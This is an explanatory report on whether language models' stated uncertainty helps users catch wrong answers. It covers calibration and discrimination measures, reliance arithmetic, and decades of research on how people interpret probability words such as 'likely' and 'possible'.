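# Can Verbalized Uncertainty From Language Models Improve Users' Error Detection?

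## What is verbalized uncertainty, and what counts as better error detection?

Verbalized uncertainty is uncertainty that a language model states in its answer, for instance by putting "probably" or "I'm not sure, but" in front of a claim. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions in fluent prose, and its prose is often just as fluent when the answer is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, but someone who saw only one of those replies would have had no reason to doubt it from the wording.

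Later models know more but still make mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a running scoreboard of model tests, includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on that test, at 79%. It answered the remaining 21% of questions incorrectly or declined to answer them.

Many researchers have therefore called for models to tell users how sure they are. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, describe the aim as reducing overreliance, in which people accept wrong answers. The usual way of scoring models discourages them from expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. (AA-Omniscience's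 net score is an exception, because it subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals.) Even if developers fixed the scoring, it would still be unclear whether stating uncertainty helps users. According to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the benefit depends on models both assessing their uncertainty and communicating it in a form that users can interpret.

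### Hedges, probability phrases and numbers

A hedge is any wording, such as "I think" or "it might be", that weakens the speaker's commitment to a statement. It signals doubt, often without indicating how much. A verbal probability phrase, such as "likely" or "almost certain", vaguely indicates how much doubt there is. Numerical confidence, such as "I'm 70% sure", appears exact.

Ordinary sentences mix these freely, and researchers classify them differently. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) sorted answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") and assertive ("definitely"), and put plain statements with no marker in the qualified group. That is defensible, but readers may well take a plain statement as a confident one. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) suggests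 that people may rely more on an answer simply because it expresses no doubt.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking it to put anything into words. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" relative to "A", "C" and "D" is a measure of the model's confidence in answer B. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters describe a two-step method. The model answers, then judges whether its answer is true or false, and the researcher uses the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence. Below, "model confidence" means either a numerical estimate like these or a number that researchers elicit from the model separately from the text the user sees.

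### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes this condition as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

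Real models miss this mark by some amount, and the usual summary of the miss is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on), compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

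Here B is the number of bins, N the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right and conf(b) their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. Accuracy is 10 points below confidence in the upper bin and equal to it in the lower bin, so the ECE is 0.05. A perfect score is 0, and an overconfident model and an underconfident one can get the same score because ECE doesn't distinguish the direction of the error.

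Discrimination is a separate property: how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties worth half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n_R \times n_W}$$

W is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, T is the number of ties, and n_R and n_W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A score of 1 means the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, and 0.5 is what guessing would score. The model above has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 of them and the same confidence in 1,000, which gives an AUC of 0.62. So a model with a small calibration error can still be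 rather poor at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

In the extreme case it cannot mark them at all. Imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and calls every answer "60% likely". All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so its AUC is 0.5. The user learns something true about the model as a whole and nothing about the answer on the screen. (The half point for ties matters here. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, print the formula without it, which would give this model a score of 0. With finely graded numbers the difference is negligible, but a model that chooses among three or four phrases produces ties constantly.)

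A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly while being poorly calibrated. If it puts 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, its AUC is 1, but if it is right 60% of the time, its ECE is about 0.39. A user who knew that 98% meant a wrong answer could catch every error, while one who took the numbers at face value would accept every answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses similar toy cases to show that neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other.

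Real measurements also show that a low calibration error does not guarantee that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones well. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's verbal confidence with an internal signal and with a signal based on behavioral consensus. Their calibration errors, each measured on a somewhat different set of questions, were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank. But the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of verbal confidence, where resolution is the degree to which accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, one method had a low calibration error on a benchmark, but its AUCs were only about 0.7 on the two models tested, compared with 0.93 and 0.88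 for a rival method.

Calibration is also harder to measure for words, because "probably" has no calibration error until someone assigns it a number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) therefore uses ECE for numerical confidence and Yule's Y for wording. Yule's Y measures the association between two yes-or-no variables, such as whether an answer sounds confident and whether it is right. This makes it closer to a measure of discrimination, although the paper presents both results as calibration.

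### What users do with 100 answers

A model's ability to discriminate between right and wrong answers is only useful if it helps users tell them apart. To measure how well users do this, researchers need both the share of right answers that users accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. The gap between the two acceptance rates shows how well users distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a gap of zero means that they don't distinguish them at all.

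Consider 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. A user who sees no hedges accepts 90% of both kinds, or 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The developer then adds hedges, and the user might become more careful in one of two ways. Under blanket caution, the user trusts everything less and accepts 70% of both kinds, or 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. The user accepts six fewer wrong answers but also 14 fewer right ones, and the gap between the two acceptance rates is still zero. Under selective caution, the user mainly doubts the wrong answers, and accepts 60 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

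| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Gap between the rates | Final accuracy if rejecting means choosing the opposite | Final accuracy if the user looks up rejected answers and gets 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63 (90%) | 27 (90%) | 0 points | 66% | 72% |
| Blanket caution | 49 (70%) | 21 (70%) | 0 points | 58% | 76% |
| Selective caution | 60 (86%) | 12 (40%) | 46 points | 78% | 85% |

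A gap of 46 points corresponds to an AUC of 0.73 for the user's accept-or-reject decisions.

The last two columns show why a user's final accuracy is an unreliable guide to error detection. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) analyzes yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting the model's answer means picking the other one. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and a person accepts 70% of its answers at random, the expected result is 49 correct acceptances and 9 correct rejections. That is 58% accuracy, worse than the model alone. The paper proves that a person who accepts answers at random can never be expected to beat a model that is right more than half the time. It also defines "over-reliance" as accepting a larger share of answers than the model gets right, so a 70% acceptance rate is exactly the right amount of reliance here. The person still gets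 42 questions wrong, which is a good reason to measure overreliance only on the answers the model gets wrong.

The picture changes once the user can check elsewhere. Suppose that people look up every answer they reject and get 90% of those questions right. Now blanket caution raises accuracy, from 72% to 76%, with no improvement at all in telling right from wrong. The user has simply moved 20 questions from a source that is right 70% of the time to one that is right 90% of the time. In general, blanket caution pays whenever the user's own check is more accurate than the model, and the worse the model, the easier that is. The condition is plausibly met in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the system answered half the questions wrongly and participants were free to search the web. (The arithmetic assumes that checking works equally well on all questions. Questions that defeat the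 model may be harder to look up too, which would shrink the gains from catching its errors.)

Taken to its limit, this logic implies that users should ignore the model. A user who looked up all 100 questions would get 90 right, more than with selective caution, but would need 100 searches. Selective caution is valuable because it makes checking more efficient. With it, the user checks 28 answers and catches 18 errors, while with blanket caution the user checks 30 and catches 9.

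Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, when an interface makes people more trusting. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants could also see the system's separate assessments of the photos and of the technical specifications. When the two agreed, these participants followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, although the researchers had designed the task so that agreement did not predict correctness. When a system is usually right, following it more can raise the joint score of person and machine, and someone looking only at that score might conclude that people had become better judges. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only the joint outcome, while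 others measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately. Only separate rates can show whether hedges improve error detection. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a slightly stricter definition of appropriate reliance, in which people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and also act on the difference.

### Four links between a model's doubt and a user's decision

Hedges can produce selective caution only if the model has a usable signal of which answers are likely to be wrong, its wording conveys that signal, and users interpret the wording correctly and can act on it.

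A model's confidence sometimes doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* includes a hard set of medical image questions that the models answered correctly only about 20% of the time. On that set, every method for eliciting confidence had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so no way of phrasing the confidence could have helped a user detect errors.

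More often, a model has some signal of whether its answer is right, but its wording loses part of that signal. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence computed from token probabilities generally separates right from wrong answers better than the confidence a model states when asked. Training can reduce this loss. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training shifted a model's errors from high to low stated confidence without lowering its confidence everywhere. This is the model's counterpart to selective caution in users.

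The confidence a listener perceives can differ from both the model's internal confidence and the confidence it puts into words, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes all three in its title. Much information can be lost between the first stage and the last. Steyvers and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence and only 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations, though that comparison does not separate what was lost in the writing from what was lost in the reading. Readers may not take even a well-placed hedge as a warning. A few participants in the study by Kim and colleagues thought the system hedged to avoid liability.

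Acting on a hedge helps only if the user has an alternative that is more likely to be right than the doubtful answer. In the 100-answer example, the selective user rejects 28 answers, of which 10 were right, so any substitute that is right more than 36% of the time is an improvement. Under blanket caution, the rejected answers are right 70% of the time, the same as the model's average, so the substitute has to be right more often than that. Well-placed hedges therefore make even a mediocre second source worth consulting. A user with no second source and no better guess may do best to accept the model's answer, even if they understand the hedge perfectly.

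## What numbers do people attach to words such as "likely" and "possible"?

Readers often take a different probability from a phrase than its writer intended. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a US National Intelligence Estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the chairman and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

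Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by drawing up a table. They first picked 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but gave up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them anyway. For the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five levels between certainty and impossibility:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
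|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The levels have gaps between them (no phrase covers a chance of 15%), and a note to readers puts "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", at about 25% rather than 30%. "Possible" has no number. Kent wanted to reserve it for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to forbid adjectives such as "serious" before it.

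The agencies never adopted the table. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" thought it gave language false precision. He admitted that they had a point, because many readers are "poets" too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Sticking to five phrases would also have made the estimates painful to write. Writers kept introducing new synonyms, and drafters could not tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had added was not on the list.

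In a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on 41 expressions, in steps of ten. He counted a consensus where at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most frequent one. Analysts reached consensus on "probably", which 90% of them put close to 75%, and on "likely", which 83% put close to 70%. They did not reach it on "possibly", which 53% put close to 50%, or on "serious possibility", where the figure was 49% and the answers had two separate peaks. Policy officers generally gave lower numbers than analysts, as they had in 1951, though their most frequent answer for "serious possibility" was higher.

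The 50% for "possibly" could mean either even odds or no particular odds, because Wark recorded the mean when someone marked several numbers. A person who thought that "possibly" covered anything from 10% to 90% counted as 50%.

### Averages agree better than people do

Psychologists studied the same question with larger lists and more varied groups. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, collected estimates for 41 phrases from 188 people. "Quite likely" averaged 79% and "quite unlikely" 11%, so the two were not symmetrical around 50%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), tested 18 expressions. They asked for the best single number for each phrase, the range of numbers that fitted it, and the phrases that suited each multiple of 5%. The three methods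 gave similar results. "Probable" and "likely" meant the same thing, and, as in the earlier study, positive phrases such as "likely" were closer to 50% than their negatives, except for phrases built on "chance".

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) compiled the averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions, with groups that included students, physicians and science writers. The averages for most expressions differed only modestly between studies, which Mosteller and Youtz took as a sign that a standard code might work. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Professional training seems to matter little to the typical reading. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller found almost the same medians for 12 expressions among physicians, medical students and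 other professionals. The typical reading of some phrases has also barely changed in half a century. In *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), an internet survey of mostly undergraduates, the median for "almost certain" was 95%, two points from the figure in the 1964 table.

However, agreement between averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because averages can match closely even when individual readers disagree, and each user relies on their own reading of a phrase. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which individual readings had a standard deviation of 13 points for "likely" and 21 points for "unlikely". If readings follow a bell curve, two random readers will differ on average by about 15 points on "likely" and 23 on "unlikely", while the averages of two groups of 100 readers will differ by only about 1.5 and 2.3 points.

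Seeing a term in context does not necessarily make people agree on its meaning. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, describe a 1982 study in which Beyth-Marom had political forecasters translate 14 common terms into numbers twice, first in isolation and then inside paragraphs from their own organization's reports. For most terms, the forecasters disagreed more the second time. One explanation Beyth-Marom offered was that they were giving their own opinion of how likely the event was instead of interpreting the term.

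### From a number to a curve

A single number also poorly describes what a phrase means to one person, since someone who translates "probable" as 75% would hardly object to using it for 70%. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) therefore describes each phrase with a curve, called a membership function, that shows how well the phrase fits each probability between 0 and 1. The curve's height is 0 where the phrase does not fit at all, 1 where it fits completely, and in between where it fits to some degree.

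Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, measured such curves for 20 graduate students. A screen showed a phrase above a spinner with a red and a yellow sector. The yellow share of the spinner was the probability, so the students never saw a number. They moved an arrow to the far right of a line if the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow very well, and to the far left if it did not describe it at all. For "probable", the yellow share took six values from 50% to 95%, and each came up twice. The researchers averaged the two ratings and rescaled them so that the highest became 1. With invented ratings for one person, the calculation looks like this:

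| Yellow share of the spinner | 50% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 = far left, 1 = far right) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Membership (rating divided by 0.90) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

For this person "probable" fits 77% best, and that is presumably the answer they would give if a survey allowed only one number. Another way to boil the curve down is to average the probabilities, weighting each by its membership value μ(p):

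$$W = \frac{\sum_p p\,\mu(p)}{\sum_p \mu(p)} = \frac{2.596}{3.5} \approx 0.74$$

The curve also explains why people give wide or narrow ranges for the same word. If this person accepts any probability with a membership of at least 0.5, "probable" runs from 59% to 86%. If they insist on 0.8, it runs only from 68% to 77%. Two people with identical curves could therefore report quite different ranges because one is stricter than the other. (The curve is not a probability distribution. The 0.5 at 59% means that "probable" is a middling description of a 59% chance, not that a speaker who uses the word has a 50% chance of meaning 59%.)

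About 90% of the real curves rose steadily, fell steadily or had a single peak, as expected if they reflect meaning rather than noise. But their shapes differed. Of the 40 curves that Rapoport and colleagues obtained for "probable" and "likely", two per person from two measuring methods, 20 had a single peak and 17 rose all the way to 95%. Someone with a rising curve thinks "likely" fits a 95% chance better than a 75% chance and may hear it as an endorsement of the answer, while someone whose curve peaks at 75% may hear it as a warning that the answer is some way from certain. The experiment did not test these two phrases below 50%, so it can't show the lowest probability they fit.

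Some phrases cover a much wider range of probabilities than others. When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could represent, the median range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". A user who reads that an answer is "possibly" right learns very little, even if the user and the writer interpret the word the same way.

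### Disagreement between people and within one person

The membership studies suggest that individuals are fairly consistent. Rapoport and colleagues repeated their session after a day or two, and the correlation between a student's two sets of ratings averaged 0.86. In their review, Budescu and Wallsten cite three more studies, one of army personnel, one of psychology students and faculty, and one of children aged 9 to 15. All three found much more variation between people than within them. People also choose different words. In one experiment, 20 participants came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities.

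In 2005, Dhami and Wallsten compared people's personal vocabularies and found that phrases with the same rank had similar meanings. One person's third-strongest phrase means roughly the same as another person's, even when the words differ. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which phrase belongs at each rank. If a model keeps to a few phrases, users may be able to learn their order, though the experiment did not test this.

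Other evidence suggests that individuals are less consistent. In a 1988 experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 20 people judged each of 11 spinners six times, using words of their own choice. They often used the same word for quite different spinners. In about half the cases, the probabilities described by a given term varied more within one person's judgments than between people. The range of probabilities a phrase seems to cover also depends on how it is measured. Rapoport and colleagues got broader curves from direct ratings than from comparisons between pairs of spinners in 52 of 100 cases, and narrower curves in 11.

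These findings are compatible, because reading a word and choosing one are different tasks. A person can interpret "likely" as about 70% every time and still use it for any probability from 60% to 85%. People seem to be more consistent when reading these words than when choosing them, which is encouraging for hedged answers, since the user only has to read them.

Differences between readers affect error detection differently from inconsistency within one reader. Suppose a model says "almost certainly" before answers that are right 95% of the time and "probably" before answers that are right 70% of the time. Ann takes "probably" to mean 60% and Ben takes it to mean 85%. Both check any answer that they think has less than an 80% chance of being right. Ann checks every "probably" answer and Ben checks none, so the hedges help only Ann find errors. Both rank the two phrases in the same order,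 so their confidence ratings would have the same AUC. Ben's problem is calibration, and telling him how often "probably" answers are right could solve it. A reader who took "probably" to mean 60% on one answer and 97% on the next would not rank the phrases consistently, and correcting their average interpretation would not fix that. Different people also sometimes rank phrases differently, as Budescu and Wallsten had found earlier when they asked people to rank them directly.

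### Health terms and their official definitions

Medicine offers the largest collection of readings from ordinary people. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found 24 studies in which laypeople had put numbers on a total of 145 terms. Few of those terms appeared in enough studies to pool. Among those that did:

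| Term | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The alarming figures in the last column come from only four studies and depend on the most extreme person in them, so they are weak evidence of how far apart two typical patients are. The differences between study averages are more reliable, since one careless respondent can't move an average far. The average for "common" varied across studies, while the average for "probable" was stable. "Very common" averaged 60%, barely more than "common", so adding "very" did not reliably raise readers' estimates.

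Readers can differ much more from a word's official definition than they do from one another. European Commission guidelines for drug labels define a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, but the average layperson reads "rare" as about 10%, which is at least a hundred times as much. "Common" officially means 1% to 10%, but the average reading is 59%. Andreadis and colleagues calculate that, across two studies with a total of 1,053 participants, an average of 70% gave numbers outside the official range. Someone who reads such a label without the definition will probably overestimate the danger by a large margin, and two readers who agree with each other may both be wrong about what the writer meant.

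### Climate reports and the pull toward the middle

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also defines its vocabulary. In its reports, "likely" means a chance above 66% and "very likely" above 90%, while "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu and colleagues ran studies in which they showed members of the public sentences from these reports and asked what probabilities the authors intended. Wintle and colleagues report that in one of these studies, the average answer was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". These averages are 10 points apart, compared with at least 33 points for the official ranges, even though two thirds of the participants had access to the definitions.

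Averaging could explain part of this pull toward the middle. If the intended chance is 95%, a reader can overshoot by at most 5 points but can undershoot by up to 95. If nine readers in ten answer 95% and the tenth answers 20%, the average falls to 87.5%, although nearly everyone understood. But a few stray answers would not bring the average for "likely" down to 54%. A large share of readers must have answered near or below 50%.

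The panel's table may also be to blame, because it gives "likely" no upper limit. "Likely" therefore officially includes everything that is "very likely", but a reader might reasonably assume that it stops at 90%. Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and colleagues in which readings moved less toward the middle when the definition gave both ends of the range, such as "66–100%", than when it gave only "> 66%". Budescu and colleagues also found that readings varied with people's political ideology and their beliefs about climate change, and changing the numbers in the table would not remove that variation.

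### Does a table of meanings fix the problem?

One way to improve a table is to base it on how people already read the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this for the climate panel's vocabulary. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 among four phrases, without overlaps, and used people's readings to set the boundaries. One of their methods puts the boundary between neighboring phrases, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", at the number that people associate equally often with both. The resulting table conveyed the intended meaning better than the official one.

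A table of definitions helps only readers who look at it. Budescu and colleagues found that participants who had a link to the panel's definitions clicked on it only one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues tested this more fully with 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. They used the official vocabulary of US intelligence, which follows the spirit of the 1964 table and gives each phrase its own range of probabilities. Participants read eight sentences from intelligence reports, two each with "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". After each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the full table, a third could see the range by hovering over the phrase, and a fourth saw the range in brackets right after the phrase.

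The researchers then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one, as a share of the full span covered by the two ranges. The official range for "likely" is 55% to 80%. A reader who answered 60% to 90% would share 20 percentage points out of a full span of 35, an overlap of 57%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
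|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets doubled the overlap, and the other two formats hardly helped. Fewer than half of the participants opened the table or used the mouse-over range even once, although the instructions for the mouse-over group mentioned the feature. Those who did use them reached overlaps of 44% and 49%, well short of the brackets, perhaps because they looked up only some of the phrases. On average, they looked up two of the eight in the table group and between four and five in the mouse-over group. Explaining what a chatbot means by "likely" on a help page would probably work no better than the linked table.

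Even when the range was printed beside the phrase, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside it. Across the experiment, readers put "likely" at 73% on average, above the official midpoint of 67.5%, and their readings were still too high when the range was given in brackets. In the climate study, the average reading of "likely" was too low, so a writer cannot correct for readers by always choosing a stronger word. Readings of "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied more than those of their positive counterparts, possibly because negative phrases draw attention to an event not happening. People who were better with numbers stayed somewhat closer to the official ranges.

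Some of the gain from brackets must also be copying. A participant who sees "likely (55–80%)" can type in 55 and 80 without thinking about the word "likely". Copying is fine if the only aim is to communicate a probability, but it does not show that participants have learned the word's official meaning and would apply it without the brackets. Even long practice with a fixed vocabulary may not achieve that. The US National Weather Service allows its forecasters to say "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30% to 50%. Budescu and Wallsten report that when researchers gave forecasters the same word in sentences about medical events, their interpretations varied with the event, and the average for one event fell to 18%.

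## What do probability phrases convey besides a number?

Two phrases can stand for about the same probability and still lead people to opposite decisions. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment that he and Wibecke Brun published in 1999. Participants decided whether to advise a patient to try a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help recommended it, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Teigen puts both phrases at 30% to 35%. In a third group, which saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

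Teigen and Brun explain the difference by directionality. "Some possibility" is positive because it draws attention to the treatment working, while "quite uncertain" is negative because it draws attention to the treatment failing. Direction does not depend on how high the probability is. "A slight possibility" is positive even though it conveys a low probability, and "not completely certain" is negative even though it can convey a fairly high one. Researchers have found the same contrast in English, Norwegian, French, Chinese and Japanese.

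### How to tell which way a phrase points

Teigen and Brun introduced the standard test of a phrase's direction, meaning whether it leads people to think of reasons for or against an outcome, in 1995. Teigen (2025) calls it an "acid test". When people complete a sentence such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…", they usually give reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. If the sentence begins "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up", they give reasons against one, such as new oil fields. Almost everyone agrees on the direction of most phrases. The exceptions include "a small probability", which can prompt either sort of reason, and "a fifty-fifty chance", which prompts both.

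A simpler way to test whether a phrase is positive or negative is to add "very", which raises the probability of a positive phrase ("very likely") and lowers that of a negative one ("very unlikely"). Researchers can also ask what follows from a statement. For example, a tennis player who has "a chance" of winning may feel hopeful, while one whose victory is "uncertain" should prepare to lose. People tend to interpret numerical probabilities positively. When they completed "The team has a 30% chance of success, because…", they gave reasons for success as often as not.

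Direction also affects which forecaster seems right afterwards. Teigen asked people to imagine that the oil price had reached the level two forecasters had been discussing. Two thirds thought the forecaster who used the positive phrase had been more right, although that phrase implied a lower probability. In a study of flood forecasts by Jenkins and Harris, direction was a better predictor than probability of how correct a forecast seemed.

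It is less clear that the number stayed the same in Marianne's case, since people may read a phrase differently in a story than in isolation. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, asked 597 people about a company's stock. In isolation, "a chance" meant 42% on average and "not completely certain" meant 52%. But people who read one analyst's forecast that there was "a chance" of a rise rated a rise at 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who read that it was "not completely certain" rated it at 5.5. The gap had disappeared and, if anything, reversed. So "some possibility" may have made Marianne's advisers think the treatment was more likely to work, and that alone may explain their advice.

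Speakers do not choose between positive and negative phrases at random. In earlier work that Teigen reviews, people described a probability that had risen from 30% to 60% as "probable", but one that had fallen from 90% to 60% as "not certain". A listener who hears "not certain" can therefore reasonably infer that someone had expected a higher probability.

For error detection, the danger is that a model might vary the direction for no good reason. Suppose that two of its answers each have a one-in-three chance of being right, and it puts "possibly" before one and "it is not certain that" before the other. If users reacted like Marianne's advisers, nearly all would accept the first answer and only a third would accept the second, although both are equally likely to be wrong. (A migraine treatment may be worth trying even at long odds, so the effect on plain factual answers could well be smaller.)

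### Direction is not the same as good or bad news

Whether an event is welcome or unwelcome is its valence, and either kind of event can go with either direction:

| | Welcome event | Unwelcome event |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase points toward the event | "She has a chance of winning" | "There is a high risk of death" |
| Phrase points away from the event | "It is uncertain that she will win" | "It is unlikely that you have been infected" |

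Teigen and Brun (2003) found that people rate directionally positive phrases as more optimistic when the outcome is good. "High risk" is also directionally positive, but it is a warning. Some words themselves imply that an event is bad, such as "risk", or good, such as "hope". Others sound odd with certain events. For example, "It is very uncertain that you will fail" sounds as though the listener were trying to fail.

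A phrase's valence can change people's reactions even when they have exact statistics. In an experiment by Olchowska-Kotala that Teigen cites, people read that a medical procedure caused complications in 2 out of 1,000 patients. They rated the complications as worse when the description called them a "high risk" than when it called them a "low risk".

The distinction matters for hedged answers because a model may be claiming that something will not happen. If a chatbot says two drugs are "unlikely" to interact, the word draws the user's attention away from the interaction, which they should be considering in case the answer is wrong.

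### "I am 70% sure" and "there is a 70% chance"

Phrases also suggest where the uncertainty comes from. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something knowable (such as whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile), from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance (such as how a coin will land). They argue that "I'm 75% sure" suits epistemic uncertainty and "there is a 75% chance" suits aleatory uncertainty. Factual questions to a chatbot mostly involve epistemic uncertainty.

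Speakers do tend to choose their words this way. Ülkümen and colleagues collected 965 expressions of uncertainty published in the *New York Times* in 2008 and 2009. Speakers used "chance", "likely" or "probability", rather than "sure", "confident" or "certain", in 71% of statements about the future but only 45% of those about the past.

The evidence that listeners notice this difference is weaker. The researchers showed students pairs of statements, such as Colin's "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and Shane's "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win the poker tournament". The students decided which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. Across ten pairs, they made the predicted match 7.8 times on average, compared with the 5 expected from guessing. However, seeing the two statements side by side makes the difference in wording hard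 to miss, and a chatbot's user normally sees only one.

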